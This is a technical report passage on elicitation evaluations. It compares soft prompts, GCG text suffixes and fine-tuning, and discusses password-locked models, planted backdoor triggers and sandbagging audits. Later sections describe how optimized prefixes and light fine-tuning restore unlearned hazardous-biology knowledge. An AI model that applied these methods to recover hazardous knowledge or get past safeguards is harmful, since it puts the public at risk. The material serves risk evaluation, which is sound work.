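Akar compared soft and text inputs on a behaviour that is easy to check. The thesis starts from a steering vector that contrasts German exchanges with their English counterparts. It adds this vector, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, at the few formatting tokens between the user's question and the reply, and records the resulting states in four layers. It then looks for a suffix, an input placed after the question, that brings the unsteered model to the same states. With $a_{\ell,p}$ for the state at layer $\ell$ and position $p$, and $t_{\ell,p}$ for the target, the loss is

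$$\mathcal L=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{p}\lVert a_{\ell,p}-t_{\ell,p}\rVert^2 .$$

Akar minimized this loss with GCG over 20 tokens and, separately, with ordinary gradient descent over 20 free vectors. Each of 30 English questions got its own suffix. A reply counted as a success if a language-detection program classified it as German and it wasn't just repetition.

| Model | Strength | Soft suffix | Token suffix | Gap in points | 95% interval |
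|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.0 | 96.7% | 53.3% | 43 | 24 to 62 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0 | 93.3% | 80.0% | 13 | −4 to 30 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.0 | 93.3% | 86.7% | 7 | −8 to 22 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.0 | 70.0% | 96.7% | −27 | −44 to −9 |

The intervals in the last column come from the usual formula for the standard error of a difference between two success rates $p_S$ and $p_T$, each measured on $n$ questions:

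$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_S(1-p_S)}{n}+\frac{p_T(1-p_T)}{n}} .$$

For Gemma at strength 1.0 this gives 9.7 points, and the interval extends 1.96 times that in each direction. With 30 questions, only the first and last rows differ clearly from zero. The formula is rough for rates close to 100%, and it treats the two sets of replies as independent. Both methods were tested on the same questions, so comparing them question by question would usually give a narrower interval. The interval also excludes the randomness of the search, which Akar found changes the results between runs.

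At strength 2.0, the soft suffixes for Qwen often led to empty replies. According to Akar, such strong steering probably pushes the internal states to extremes that the model can't turn into text. The soft suffixes could match those states more closely than tokens could, which seems to have made them worse at producing German. Soft-prompt training can therefore fall short too, when it optimizes something other than the behaviour that evaluators score.

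With the better strength chosen for each method, Gemma scores 96.7% with soft suffixes and 86.7% with tokens, while Qwen scores 93.3% with soft suffixes and 96.7% with tokens. The gaps shrink to 10 and −3 points, and neither is distinguishable from zero. An evaluator who had tested Gemma only at strength 1.0 would have reported a gap of 43 points.

Other choices in the token search mattered about as much. All of these results are for Gemma-2-2B and the same 30 questions:

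| Version of the token search | Success |
|---|---|
| Match steered states at strength 2.0 | 86.7% |
| Same, but place the tokens before the question | 60.0% |
| Match steered states at strength 1.0 | 53.3% |
| Same, with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 70.0% |
| Match only the direction of the steering vector | 53.3% |
| Make a fixed German opening sentence likely | 36.7% |

Numerical precision may matter because GCG chooses between candidates whose losses are often close, and rounding to 16 bits can hide which candidate is better. If the soft suffixes had still scored 96.7%, the more precise search would have cut the gap at strength 1.0 from 43 points to 27. But the improvement was five more German replies out of 30, with an interval from −8 to 41 points. Akar considers it within the variation between runs.

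The direct search for a text prompt succeeded on most questions, but converting the soft suffixes to text by nearest-token projection produced no German replies. The projection result alone would have made the behaviour look unreachable by text.

These numbers also leave out the obvious text prompt, "Please answer in German". Akar started the search from this sentence and got nearly the same results as from a row of x's, 86.7% for Gemma and 90.0% for Qwen3-1.7B. The thesis doesn't report how often the models answer in German when given the unmodified sentence. Chat models usually follow such requests, so the true text score is probably close to 100%, and the 43-point gap mostly measures the weakness of one search. The search may even have made a working prompt worse, since it optimized for matching internal states, which didn't require keeping the sentence intact.

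Combining GCG with rewriting by a language model worked better than GCG alone. Akar also trained a single suffix on 20 questions and tested it on 30 new ones, where it made Gemma answer in German 73.3% of the time. In a second version, GPT-5.5 rewrote the half-finished suffix as fluent text after 125 steps, and GCG continued from there. That suffix succeeded on 96.7% of the new questions. It also worked on all 30 with the larger Gemma-2-9B, while the first suffix had worked on that model for only 5% of the 20 training questions. The rewriting may have helped by turning a string of fragments into something close to a request for German.

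### Finding objects in pictures

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, compares soft and text prompts on a task where people can't always put what they want into one sentence. Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts pictures as well as text, has to draw a labelled box around each object of certain kinds. The researchers used 20 specialised collections of pictures, including aerial photographs, industrial parts and medical scans, with ten labelled pictures from each for training. For each collection they trained one to three soft-prompt vectors and placed them between the picture and the text. The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when labels are correct and boxes are well placed.

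| Prompt | Score | Share of the soft prompt's gain over the handwritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the objects | 10.8 | below 0% |
| Handwritten instructions | 11.3 | 0% |
| GEPA | 11.6 | 10% |
| Model's own description of the objects | 12.2 | 31% |
| DetPO | 12.5 | 41% |
| Soft prompt | 14.2 | 100% |

DetPO, the method of Gare and colleagues, searches for text that improves detection on the training pictures. It gains 1.2 points over the handwritten prompt, and the soft prompt gains 2.9, so the best text search recovers about 41% of the soft prompt's gain. Measured from the bare list of names, it recovers 1.7 of 3.4 points, or 50%. The remaining gap is 1.7 points with either baseline, which is a good reason to report it alongside any percentage.

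The researchers sort the collections into seven fields, and no text method was best in all of them. GEPA led the other text methods on documents and sports, while DetPO led on aerial and industrial pictures. Taking the best text method in each field and weighting by the number of collections gives an average gain of about 13.2, nearly two-thirds of the soft prompt's gain. This average slightly favors text because the winners are picked by their test scores. Evaluators could avoid that by picking them on separate pictures.

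The result also depends on how many calls a user can make. The scores above come from one call per picture, covering every kind of object. With a separate call for each kind, DetPO scores 15.3, or 17.5 if a further scoring step reranks the boxes. Both are above the soft prompt's 14.2. The study treats these scores separately because they require several times as many calls, and the soft prompt might also improve with more calls. But users of a text-only service can make several calls, so they may well be able to exceed the soft prompt's single-call score.

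The score of 14.2 is uncertain because soft-prompt training depends heavily on the random seed. The researchers retrained the soft prompts for nine of the collections with two more seeds. On pictures of lacrosse games, the three runs scored 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2. Every prompt scores about zero on one of the nine collections. Across the other eight, the average was 14.0 with the original seed, 9.8 and 10.2 with the new seeds, and 10.0 with no soft prompt. One of these eight accounts for much of the drop. Without it, the new seeds averaged 9.2 and 8.9, compared with 7.5 for no soft prompt. So soft prompts probably help, but much less than the original run suggests.

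Re-testing a finished soft prompt barely changed its score, so nearly all of this variation comes from training. If the other collections vary as much as these eight, the standard deviation of a 20-collection average is about one point, more than half of the 1.7-point gap. Evaluators looking for the most a model can do may keep the best of several training runs, as long as they choose it on separate data, but they should then give the text search several runs too.

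The researchers also converted their soft prompts to text by replacing each vector with its nearest token. The text prompts scored above the baseline on six of the eight collections, and the researchers report that they retained roughly 33% of the gain on those six. Across all eight, retention falls to 24%, which is still far better than Akar's 0%. The vectors may have stayed closer to real tokens, since there were only one to three of them and training started each one from the embedding of a space.

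In another conversion, the researchers had the model describe the objects in each training picture while the soft prompt was active, then condensed the descriptions into one instruction and used it as a text prompt. This text prompt scored 12.5, the same as DetPO. The same procedure without the soft prompt scored 12.2, so the soft prompt added 0.3 points. The soft prompt raised scores on ten collections by an average of 1.9 points and lowered them on the other ten by an average of 1.4. Most of the conversion's apparent success therefore came from asking the model to describe the pictures first, which any user can do.

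A small arithmetic test shows how much such descriptions depend on the question. The researchers trained ten vectors to make a 2-billion-parameter model add or multiply two numbers without being told which operation to use. Accuracy ranged from 86% to 100%. When asked about the vectors alone, the model produced fragments in unrelated scripts, and the nearest token to every vector was the same rare musical symbol for both operations. When the researchers put two numbers after the vectors and asked for the "task prompt", the model often named the right operation. Here too, it is easier for a user to type "add these numbers" directly.

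### Matching chosen next-token probabilities

Both cases score whole replies. Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, measured something narrower and more exact, which is how closely a prompt can make a model's next-token probabilities match a chosen target. If $p(v)$ is the target probability of token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the probability that the model gives it, the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

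$$\sum_{v}p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

which is zero for a perfect match. They used prompts of five positions and compared soft prompts, text prompts and mixtures of the two on Llama-3.2-1B, with five random starts for each target.

Soft prompts generally came closer to the target than text prompts, and mixtures improved as the number of free vectors rose. But soft prompts failed on many targets. They did well when nearly all the target's probability was on a few tokens or was spread almost evenly over the vocabulary, and did worst in between. Models with random weights showed the same pattern, so training on text doesn't explain it. Different starting points often gave very different results, much as different seeds did in the detection study.

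Most of these targets were arbitrary lists of probabilities that no one would want from a model, so Wang and colleagues also created 100 targets by giving the model random strings of tokens and recording its predictions. Text prompts matched these much better than arbitrary targets whose probability was equally spread out. The string that produced each of the 100 targets matches it perfectly, so any remaining mismatch comes from the search or from its limit of five tokens. The gap for useful behaviour may therefore be smaller than the results on arbitrary targets suggest, although predicting one token is very different from completing a task.

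### Reporting a search that fell short

Suppose the evaluators of the chat website now run all of these searches. Their best text prompt completes 48 of 100 new tasks, compared with 70 for the soft prompt. Measured from the no-prompt score of 4, the text prompt achieves 67% of the soft prompt's gain. The gap between the two prompts is 22 points, with a standard error of 6.8, so the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 35.

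The evaluators have to say what they spent, because they can't try every possible prompt, and a practical search gives no guarantee that it found the best one. "We found no text prompt above 48" could describe an afternoon's work or months of computing. A useful report might contain these entries:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Soft prompt | 70 of 100 new tasks, best of five training runs |
| Best text prompt | 48 of the same 100 tasks, found by model rewriting |
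| Gap | 22 points, 95% interval 9 to 35 |
| Model runs | 640,000 for token replacement (five starts), 40,000 for rewriting |
| Access | Gradients for token replacement, text only for rewriting |
| Data | 200 worked examples with automatic marking |
| Labour | Two specialists for two weeks |
| Limits | 50,000 tokens per prompt, one call per task |

The report should also give the best text score at several points during the search. If the score was still rising at the end, a larger budget would probably have found a better prompt. A flat curve is only weak evidence that no better prompt exists, because it can also mean that one search method has stopped making progress. In Akar's search for a single German suffix, the loss barely improved after about 100 steps, yet rewriting the suffix at step 125 led to a much better one.

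### Testing the search on a planted password

The evaluators can measure how often their search misses a prompt that exists if they have a model with a hidden ability and a known text prompt that brings it out. Greenblatt and colleagues built such "password-locked" models by training a model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. One 7-billion-parameter model wrote code as badly as a 1-billion-parameter model unless it was given the password.

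For the website, the procedure could go like this:

1. Make a copy of the model and train it to answer the test tasks badly without a secret phrase and normally with it.
2. Check both scores, for example 10 without the phrase and 70 with it.
3. Train a soft prompt on the locked copy to see whether it reaches 70 as well.
4. Give the copy to searchers who don't know the phrase, with the same methods and budget as in the real search.
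5. Repeat with other phrases of different lengths.

Because the phrase is text, the best text score on the locked copy is at least 70. If the search stops at 10, it falls at least 60 points short of the best text prompt, and the true gap between soft prompts and text prompts is close to zero.

Suppose the search unlocks 12 of 20 such copies, a success rate $d$ of 60%. Before searching the real model, the evaluators thought it 50% likely that an effective text prompt existed. If $\pi$ is that prior probability, then after a failed search it becomes

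$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{1-\pi d}=\frac{0.5\times0.4}{0.7}\approx 29\%.$$

With a 95% success rate, it would fall to about 5%. Even if the search unlocked all 20 copies, it could miss up to 14% of such phrases, at 95% confidence.

This calculation assumes that the planted phrase is about as hard to find as a natural prompt, but it could be harder or easier. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a model that agrees with a user's wrong answers only after the words "Quartz ledger:". Someone testing the model couldn't infer these words from its ordinary behaviour and would have to guess them. A natural prompt usually works a little even when its wording is only roughly right, so a search can start from a rough version and improve it.

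On the other hand, the lock may be easy to bypass. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their models seem poorly suited to testing prompt-based methods, because they made no special effort to stop other prompts from unlocking them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) adds that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that hide an ability because of their own goals or reasoning. Evaluators can strengthen the lock by training the locked copy to keep answering badly when given common tricks or near misses of the password. They should also record which string unlocked it. *Patronus* (2025) searched for planted triggers in language models and found some that the attacker never intended. It also recovered more of the planted triggers with more search rounds.

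A lock added after training may also be shallower than one learned from the start. In a toy experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models locked from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock by retraining. Gaperon-8B, the public model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), avoids this problem because its developers planted a nine-token Latin phrase during its original training. The phrase makes the model switch from English to French, so evaluators can search for it without handling anything dangerous. With a vocabulary the size of Llama 3's, there are about $10^{46}$ strings of nine tokens. Random guessing would never find the phrase, so a search that finds it was guided by gradients or feedback.

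## Judging the result for a service that accepts only text

The evaluators of the chat website now have a soft-prompt score of 70, a best text score of 48 and a record of the resources the text search used. The developer has to decide how much weight to give the soft-prompt score, since visitors to the website can't send vectors.

### Whether the soft-prompt score should count

The simplest reason to set the 70 aside is that text-only users can't supply soft prompts. Nordby calls the technique "not a realistic attack vector" unless a deployment gives users the access it needs. Mishra and colleagues similarly argue that a model's misbehavior under steering is not evidence of risk from end users unless those users can change its internal states. They therefore want white-box and text-based results reported separately. A developer who relied on a combined figure might restrict a model over something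 its users can't do.

But neither paper gives a reason to ignore the 70. Nordby was explaining why the technique would be of little use to attackers, which concerns the tool rather than the ability it uncovers. Nordby also says that a text prompt with a similar effect often exists in principle, but did not test this. Reporting the results separately would also keep the 70 on record.

The first reason to count the result is that the ability is in the model's weights, provided the controls for teaching gave no sign that the soft prompt supplied it. Limits on access then determine only who can use it. A failed text search is also weak evidence that text can't reach the ability, as the planted passwords showed, and users collectively try far more prompts than evaluators do. Suppose that one in a million of the prompts people might write for this purpose would work. Evaluators who write 400 have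 a 0.04% chance of finding one. Users who write ten million will find ten on average, and any user who finds one can post it online.

This comparison exaggerates what users can do. Most of their prompts are unrelated to the capability, and many of the rest are duplicates. Users also lack the evaluators' answer key and gradients. The number of users therefore matters most when success is easy to see, such as whether a program runs.

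The developer of a hosted service can also correct a mistake. It can log requests, block a prompt that someone has posted, or withdraw the model. This reduces the harm from releasing too early, as long as the developer notices the misuse and one successful user can't do irreparable damage.

### What "text-only" covers

Many chat services accept more than text, and some developers sell businesses extra kinds of access. The table shows how much of the soft-prompt space a user can reach with each kind of access.

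| Access | What enters the model | Share of the soft-prompt space |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Vectors that an encoder computes from the pixels | Only vectors that the encoder can produce |
| Audio | Vectors that an encoder computes from the sound | Only vectors that the encoder can produce |
| Prompt embeddings | Any vectors the user sends | All of it, up to the length limit |
| Hosted soft-prompt training | Vectors that the provider trains on the user's examples | Whatever the training finds |
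| Fine-tuning | Ordinary tokens, but the weights have changed | None, though the new weights may produce the same behaviour |

The image channel is limited by which vectors the encoder can produce from pixels, not by the number of possible pictures. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels in three colours holds 24 million bits, about eighteen times the nominal capacity of twenty soft-prompt vectors of Llama 3's width. In one test in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, the request left out the object's name, so the soft prompt had to stand in for it. The trained vectors were closest to the vectors of image patches that showed the object. This suggests that a picture could do part of what a soft prompt does in such a model. When the request did name the objects, the vectors no longer resembled pictures of them.

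This channel is hard to exploit without gradients. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) studied more than 40 models and found that optimized pictures worked on a new model only if they had been optimized on many models highly similar to it. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, attribute this to the component that converts image features into the language model's vectors, which differs greatly between models. They studied models with a separate image encoder, so the explanation may not hold for models that process pictures and text together from the start. Users of a closed service rarely have a near-identical public model to practise on. But they can still upload an ordinary photograph or diagram, which can convey things that are hard to type. If the service accepts pictures, the evaluators should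 include some in their search.

Less is known about audio. According to an automated reply on vLLM's forum, *How does vllm process multimodal embedding requests*, the software merges sound and video vectors with those of the text, as it does with image vectors. The tests on images don't show how well an optimized recording would work.

A service that accepts prompt embeddings lets users send any vector in the embedding space, not only those that correspond to text. vLLM's server accepts these vectors before, after or between pieces of text in a chat message. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* documents the same feature for the company's packaged server and recommends it as a way to keep sensitive text away from the server. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* covers the feature on Amazon's own chips. In all three cases, the operator has to turn it on. The requests in NVIDIA's examples leave the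 text field empty, so a safety filter that reads only text would have nothing to check. The many services that return embeddings of a user's text for use in search engines don't give users this access, because they don't accept vectors as input.

A user who can send vectors still needs effective ones, and training them requires a copy of the model or of a closely related one. With hosted soft-prompt training, a customer could upload worked examples and use the resulting soft prompt without needing a copy of the model or access to its gradients. The evaluators' score of 70 would then apply directly to any customer with similar examples.

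Fine-tuning can match or outperform a soft prompt. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* compared soft prompts with LoRA, which trains small corrections to a model's weights. On the object-finding test, the best of six LoRA sizes scored 14.2, the same as the soft prompts. In a model that controls a robot, LoRA raised the success rate for opening a drawer from 30% to 78%, while the best soft prompt raised it only to 45%. A soft-prompt score may therefore understate what a customer with fine-tuning access can do.

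OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning for its customers. According to its documentation, organizations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026. Since July 2, only organizations that have run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can start new training jobs. They too will lose that ability on January 6, 2027, according to a notice quoted in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a thread on the company's forum. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. Tessl, a software vendor, reports that businesses can still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Visitors to a chat page can't fine-tune the model, so a developer may need separate judgements for its website and its business customers.

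Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These make it easier to search for an effective text prompt, because the searcher can see a small improvement before the reply changes, but they don't let the user enter anything other than text. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, obtained such probabilities from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't provide them.

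### Prompts carried over from other models

How much a search on a public model adds to the risk from a closed one depends on how well prompts transfer.

Gupta and colleagues use a simple model to explain why text should transfer better than vectors. Take two networks that compute exactly the same function, but let the second one store its internal vectors in rotated coordinates. Any text has the same effect on both. A vector inserted directly into the first network points in the wrong direction in the second. If $w$ is the direction that determines the output and $Q$ the rotation, the best possible insertion for the first network keeps this fraction of its effect in the second:

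$$R=\frac{w\cdot Qw}{\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the average size of $R$ is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$, which is 1.2% when $H = 4{,}096$. The effect is as likely to go in the wrong direction as the right one. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, so the figure only illustrates the problem.

Their experiments fit the argument. They trained soft prompts of 80 vectors on one language model and inserted them into independently developed models with vectors of the same width, where the prompts mostly had no effect. But the prompts carried over consistently, often at full strength, among thirteen versions of one 3-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in fine-tuning. Results varied a lot between training runs, which limits what the experiments can show. For evaluators, a closed model fine-tuned from a public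 one is a special case. If its service accepts vectors, users can train a soft prompt on the public model and expect it to work on the closed one.

Researchers have also tried converting soft prompts for use in unrelated models. Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, projected them into another model's vector space, and *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) converted them through a shared relative space. Both papers report success, but the converted prompts are still vectors, which a text-only user can't send.

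Text does not always transfer better in practice. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports moving soft prompts unchanged from Qwen3-VL-8B to the newer Qwen3.5-9B, where they raised the average score from 9.9 to 10.7, with gains on 13 collections of pictures and losses on 7. The same soft prompts had added 3.9 points on their original model, so about a fifth of the gain carried over. In a separate comparison on the newer model, the soft prompts averaged 11.6 and their text versions 9.3, and the soft prompts scored higher on 18 of 20 collections. The two averages for the soft prompts, 10.7 and 11.6, differ, so it is unclear whether the text versions did worse than no added prompt.

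Results for prompts that began as text are mixed. The prompts that Agrawal and colleagues optimized on Qwen3-8B also helped GPT-4.1 Mini, but other transfers sometimes did harm:

- *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) moved prompts from DeepSeek-V3 to Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. They usually helped, though less than on DeepSeek-V3, and in a few cases they did harm.
- *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested 49 transfers between models on chess puzzles. Accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.
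- Chlenski and colleagues moved prompts between eleven models on questions about whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. Each search had run for only 20 steps, and the recipients' answers agreed with their earlier ones 90% of the time, so these prompts may not have done much to begin with.

Prompts seem to transfer better when they spell out the task. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened worked examples as far as possible while keeping them effective on one model, then tested them on five others. Examples of about 90 and 153 tokens, shortened for two different models, kept an average accuracy of at least 90%. One shortened for Qwen-2.5-32B worked on none of the other five. Under another setting, the same procedure produced a longer example for Qwen, about 97 tokens, which worked on all five with 93% accuracy. *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language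 Models* (2026) reports that text PEZ found using gradients did worse on new image-recognition models than an unoptimized prompt. Akar's raw German suffix also transferred worse than the one rewritten as fluent text.

Averages understate the risk, because a user can try many prompts optimized on other models and needs only one that works. In the chess study, one such prompt, from a weaker model, raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%. Another raised it above the best score achieved by optimizing on DeepSeek itself. Evaluators should therefore optimize prompts on several public models, run them all on the closed model, and score the best of them on fresh tasks.

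### Changes after the test

A result can go out of date even if the service still accepts only text. For example, the service may raise its limit on prompt length, making room for more worked examples. One published series of replies shows Mishra and colleagues' Llama model still refusing with 16 examples in the prompt but no longer refusing with 32. Evaluators whose service had room for only 16 would have concluded that examples don't work.

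The developer may also update the model. Chlenski and colleagues removed sentences from prompts one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the model's answer. Repeated runs of GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.95, but the correlation with results from about two months earlier was 0.89. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it fell from 1.00 to 0.93. Models that the team ran on fixed weights reproduced their results exactly. A hosted model can therefore start to respond differently to the same text while keeping its name, which may change which prompts from the original search work.

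The evaluators can check each new version with little compute by rerunning the soft prompt and the best few hundred text prompts from the original search. Given the Llama results, the soft prompt will probably still work if the new version is fine-tuned from the old one. If it stops working, the evaluators need to train a new soft prompt before concluding that the ability is gone.

If the weights leaked, anyone with a copy could immediately reach the soft-prompt score. They could also run a gradient-guided text search on the exact model behind the website, with no loss in transfer, and post the prompts they find. The developer could then retrain or filter the model on its own servers, but it couldn't change the leaked copies.

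### Reaching a decision

Before testing, the developer should fix two numbers: the score at which the model would give a user serious help, and the highest acceptable probability that text-only users reach that score within a set period. The more severe the harm, the lower that probability should be. The evaluators can then proceed as follows:

1. If the best text prompt reaches the threshold, treat the ability as available to every user.
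2. If both the soft prompt and the best text prompt fall short, the soft-prompt result gives no extra reason to restrict the service.
3. If only the soft prompt reaches the threshold, list the channels open to each group of users. For anyone who can send vectors, use the soft-prompt score. For anyone who can fine-tune, use the score of a fine-tuned copy.
4. For everyone else, estimate the probability $q$ that a good enough text prompt exists and the search missed it. The planted-password test supplies the search's success rate, and a small measured gap is a reason to start from a higher prior.
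5. Estimate the probability $f$ that users would find such a prompt during the period and the probability $\ell$ that the weights leak. If the two routes are independent, the probability that someone reaches the ability is

$$P=1-(1-qf)(1-\ell).$$

6. If $P$ is above the limit, search further, add safeguards or hold back the release.
7. List the changes that would require a new test, such as an update, a longer prompt limit, a new kind of input or the release of a similar public model.

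The numbers in the following case are invented. The website's developer sets the threshold at 60 of 100 tasks and the period at one year. It will accept a probability of up to 5% for a serious but contained harm, and up to 1% for a harm that could kill many people. Only the soft prompt reaches the threshold, so the decision depends on the channels and the search.

The developer had also planned to sell fine-tuning to 40 business customers. A fine-tuned copy completes 72 tasks, so those customers' models could pass the threshold. The developer postpones the plan until it can screen their training data.

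Visitors to the website can only type. The first search unlocked 12 of 20 planted passwords, which lowers the 50% prior to $q=29\%$. The evaluators set $f$ at 30%, because visitors lack an answer key, and $\ell$ at 2%. This gives $P\approx10\%$, above both limits. They then spend five times as much on a second search, which unlocks 19 of 20 passwords, but its best prompt for the real model completes only 49 tasks. This lowers $q$ to about 5% and $P$ to about 3%.

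That chance is low enough for the contained harm but not for the harm that could kill many people. More searching would not change this, because the chance of the weights leaking is 2% on its own. The developer would have to secure the weights better or remove the ability from the model.

The estimate also depends on the prior, so the evaluators report three versions:

| Prior that a good enough text prompt exists | $P$ after the first search | $P$ after the larger search |
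|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 2% |
| 50% | 10% | 3% |
| 80% | 20% | 7% |

Someone who thinks a good text prompt very likely exists would refuse to open the website, even for the contained harm. The developer considers a 50% probability reasonable, because two well-funded searches stopped improving more than ten tasks short of the threshold. It therefore opens the website. Six months later, it wants to add picture uploads and raise the prompt limit from 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The evaluators search again with pictures and longer prompts before either change is released.

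## Judging the result for a model with public weights

Suppose the developer of the chat website wants to publish the model's weights. Publishing them raises $\ell$, the probability that outsiders get the weights, to 1 in the formula for the website. $P$ then equals 1 whatever the text search found, because anyone who downloads the model can load the twenty vectors and get the score of 70.

### Sharing the vectors

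Only one person has to train the soft prompt, because it works on every unmodified copy of the model. A soft prompt of twenty vectors, each with 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers, takes up about 164 kilobytes. Someone without training data or technical skill can download it along with the weights.

Anyone who has the weights can also run the model as a service and put the soft prompt's vectors in front of every customer's message. The customers then have text-only access to a model that already has the soft prompt in place. The evaluators ran their text search on the model without the soft prompt, so the result is weak evidence about what these customers can do.

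Anyone who has the weights can use an ability equally well whether the soft prompt taught it or drew it out, so the evaluators should ask whether other people could get equally good training data. Any competent holder of the weights can repeat the training if the 200 worked examples came from public sources, but few can if specialists wrote them in private, unless someone posts the trained soft prompt.

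### What a soft prompt adds to fine-tuning

Someone who holds the weights can also change them, and this often takes less work. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to unlearn hazardous biology, then tried to restore the knowledge with eleven attacks. One attack, which optimized a limited change to the embeddings of a fixed opening line, took 600 forward and 600 backward passes. They report 1 to 16 of each for fine-tuning, although the settings they list include runs of up to 50 steps. The compute per pass varies with the length of the text, but fine-tuning clearly didn't take more compute overall.

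It didn't need hazardous data either. The embedding attack used 64 multiple-choice questions from the test's own collection. One fine-tuning run took a single step on 64 passages from non-hazardous biology papers and raised test accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods.

Training a soft prompt takes about as much skill as training a LoRA, since Hugging Face's free library handles both. A soft prompt takes less memory to train than full fine-tuning, because the software keeps training statistics for only 81,920 numbers instead of billions. The finished file is also smaller than a LoRA's. A rank-16 LoRA correction to a single 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix contains 131,072 numbers, and a model has many such matrices. But savings in memory and file size hardly matter to someone who wants one hazardous ability.

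Fine-tuning matched or beat soft prompts in the object-finding, robot and counting tests, so a soft-prompt score is a lower bound on what someone with the weights can do. They could probably do much better than that score if the task requires a procedure the model hasn't learned, if they have a lot of good data, or if the model has to use tools over many steps and could improve with practice.

If a soft prompt's score is above the threshold, evaluators don't need to fine-tune the model, because the score is a lower bound on its ability. The website's developer had set the threshold at 60 tasks, and the soft prompt reached 70. If it had reached only 40, the evaluators would have had to fine-tune the model before drawing a conclusion about people who have the weights.

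### Bringing back deleted knowledge

A developer might try to make a hazardous model safe to publish by first making it unlearn the dangerous knowledge. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) were early to use optimized embeddings to test unlearning. They took a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, and used GPT-4 to write 55 questions about the books. They then optimized vectors to make the model begin its reply cooperatively. The target openings didn't contain the answers, unlike those Chen and colleagues later used, so the vectors could not simply have stored the answers.

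| Model and method | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, one attempt | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, 100 sampled replies to the plain question | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, one optimized vector, normal output | 25.5% |
| Same, also reading answers from the middle layers | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, optimized vectors and repeated sampling together | 38.2% |

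The vector in the table was the same for all questions. Longer soft prompts did no better, and twenty vectors brought the normal output down to 16.4%. In a separate test, vectors trained on a quarter of the questions recovered 28.6% of the answers to the rest, which is further evidence that the vectors elicited knowledge the model already had.

The best embedding result, 30.9%, depends on reading the middle layers, which a soft prompt doesn't do. With normal output, the optimized vector answered 14 questions, and sampling replies to plain text answered about 15, so this experiment shows no advantage of soft prompts over text. Both counts treat a question as answered if any of many replies contains the correct answer, and a user who doesn't know the answer couldn't pick it out. The original model had only one attempt per question, which is probably why the combined method could beat it.

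Schwinn and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on facts about invented writers and then made it unlearn some of them. They measured how many words the replies shared with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Replies to ordinary questions scored 0.26 to 0.28, and replies elicited with optimized vectors scored 0.49 to 0.54. Some of this rise may come from replies that have the right form but the wrong facts. Running the same attack on a Llama 2 that was never trained on these facts would show how much of the rise comes from form alone.

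### Whether text recovers the same knowledge

The Harry Potter model's knowledge was even easier to recover with text than these figures suggest. Chen and colleagues noticed in early trials that the model produced all the supposedly forgotten information in the usual chat format when they reworded the questions by hand.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studied a more serious case, knowledge of hazardous biology. It compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with ordinary training to refuse. The model, Zephyr-7B, scored 64.4% before any protection on WMDP-Bio, a test of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%.

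| Protection | Accuracy afterwards | With an optimized text prefix | After fine-tuning on 10 passages without the hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 49.0% | 57.0% |

The text prefixes restored 47% to 70% of the lost accuracy, and fine-tuning restored 66% to 92%. The team found the prefixes by adapting GCG and optimizing on six questions that the original model answered correctly and the protected model did not.

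A model can recover its test score without giving useful help. RMU makes a model produce gibberish on hazardous topics. Łucki and colleagues found prefixes that got it to converse again, but many of its answers were wrong and overconfident. The prefixes with the best test scores didn't always restore conversation.

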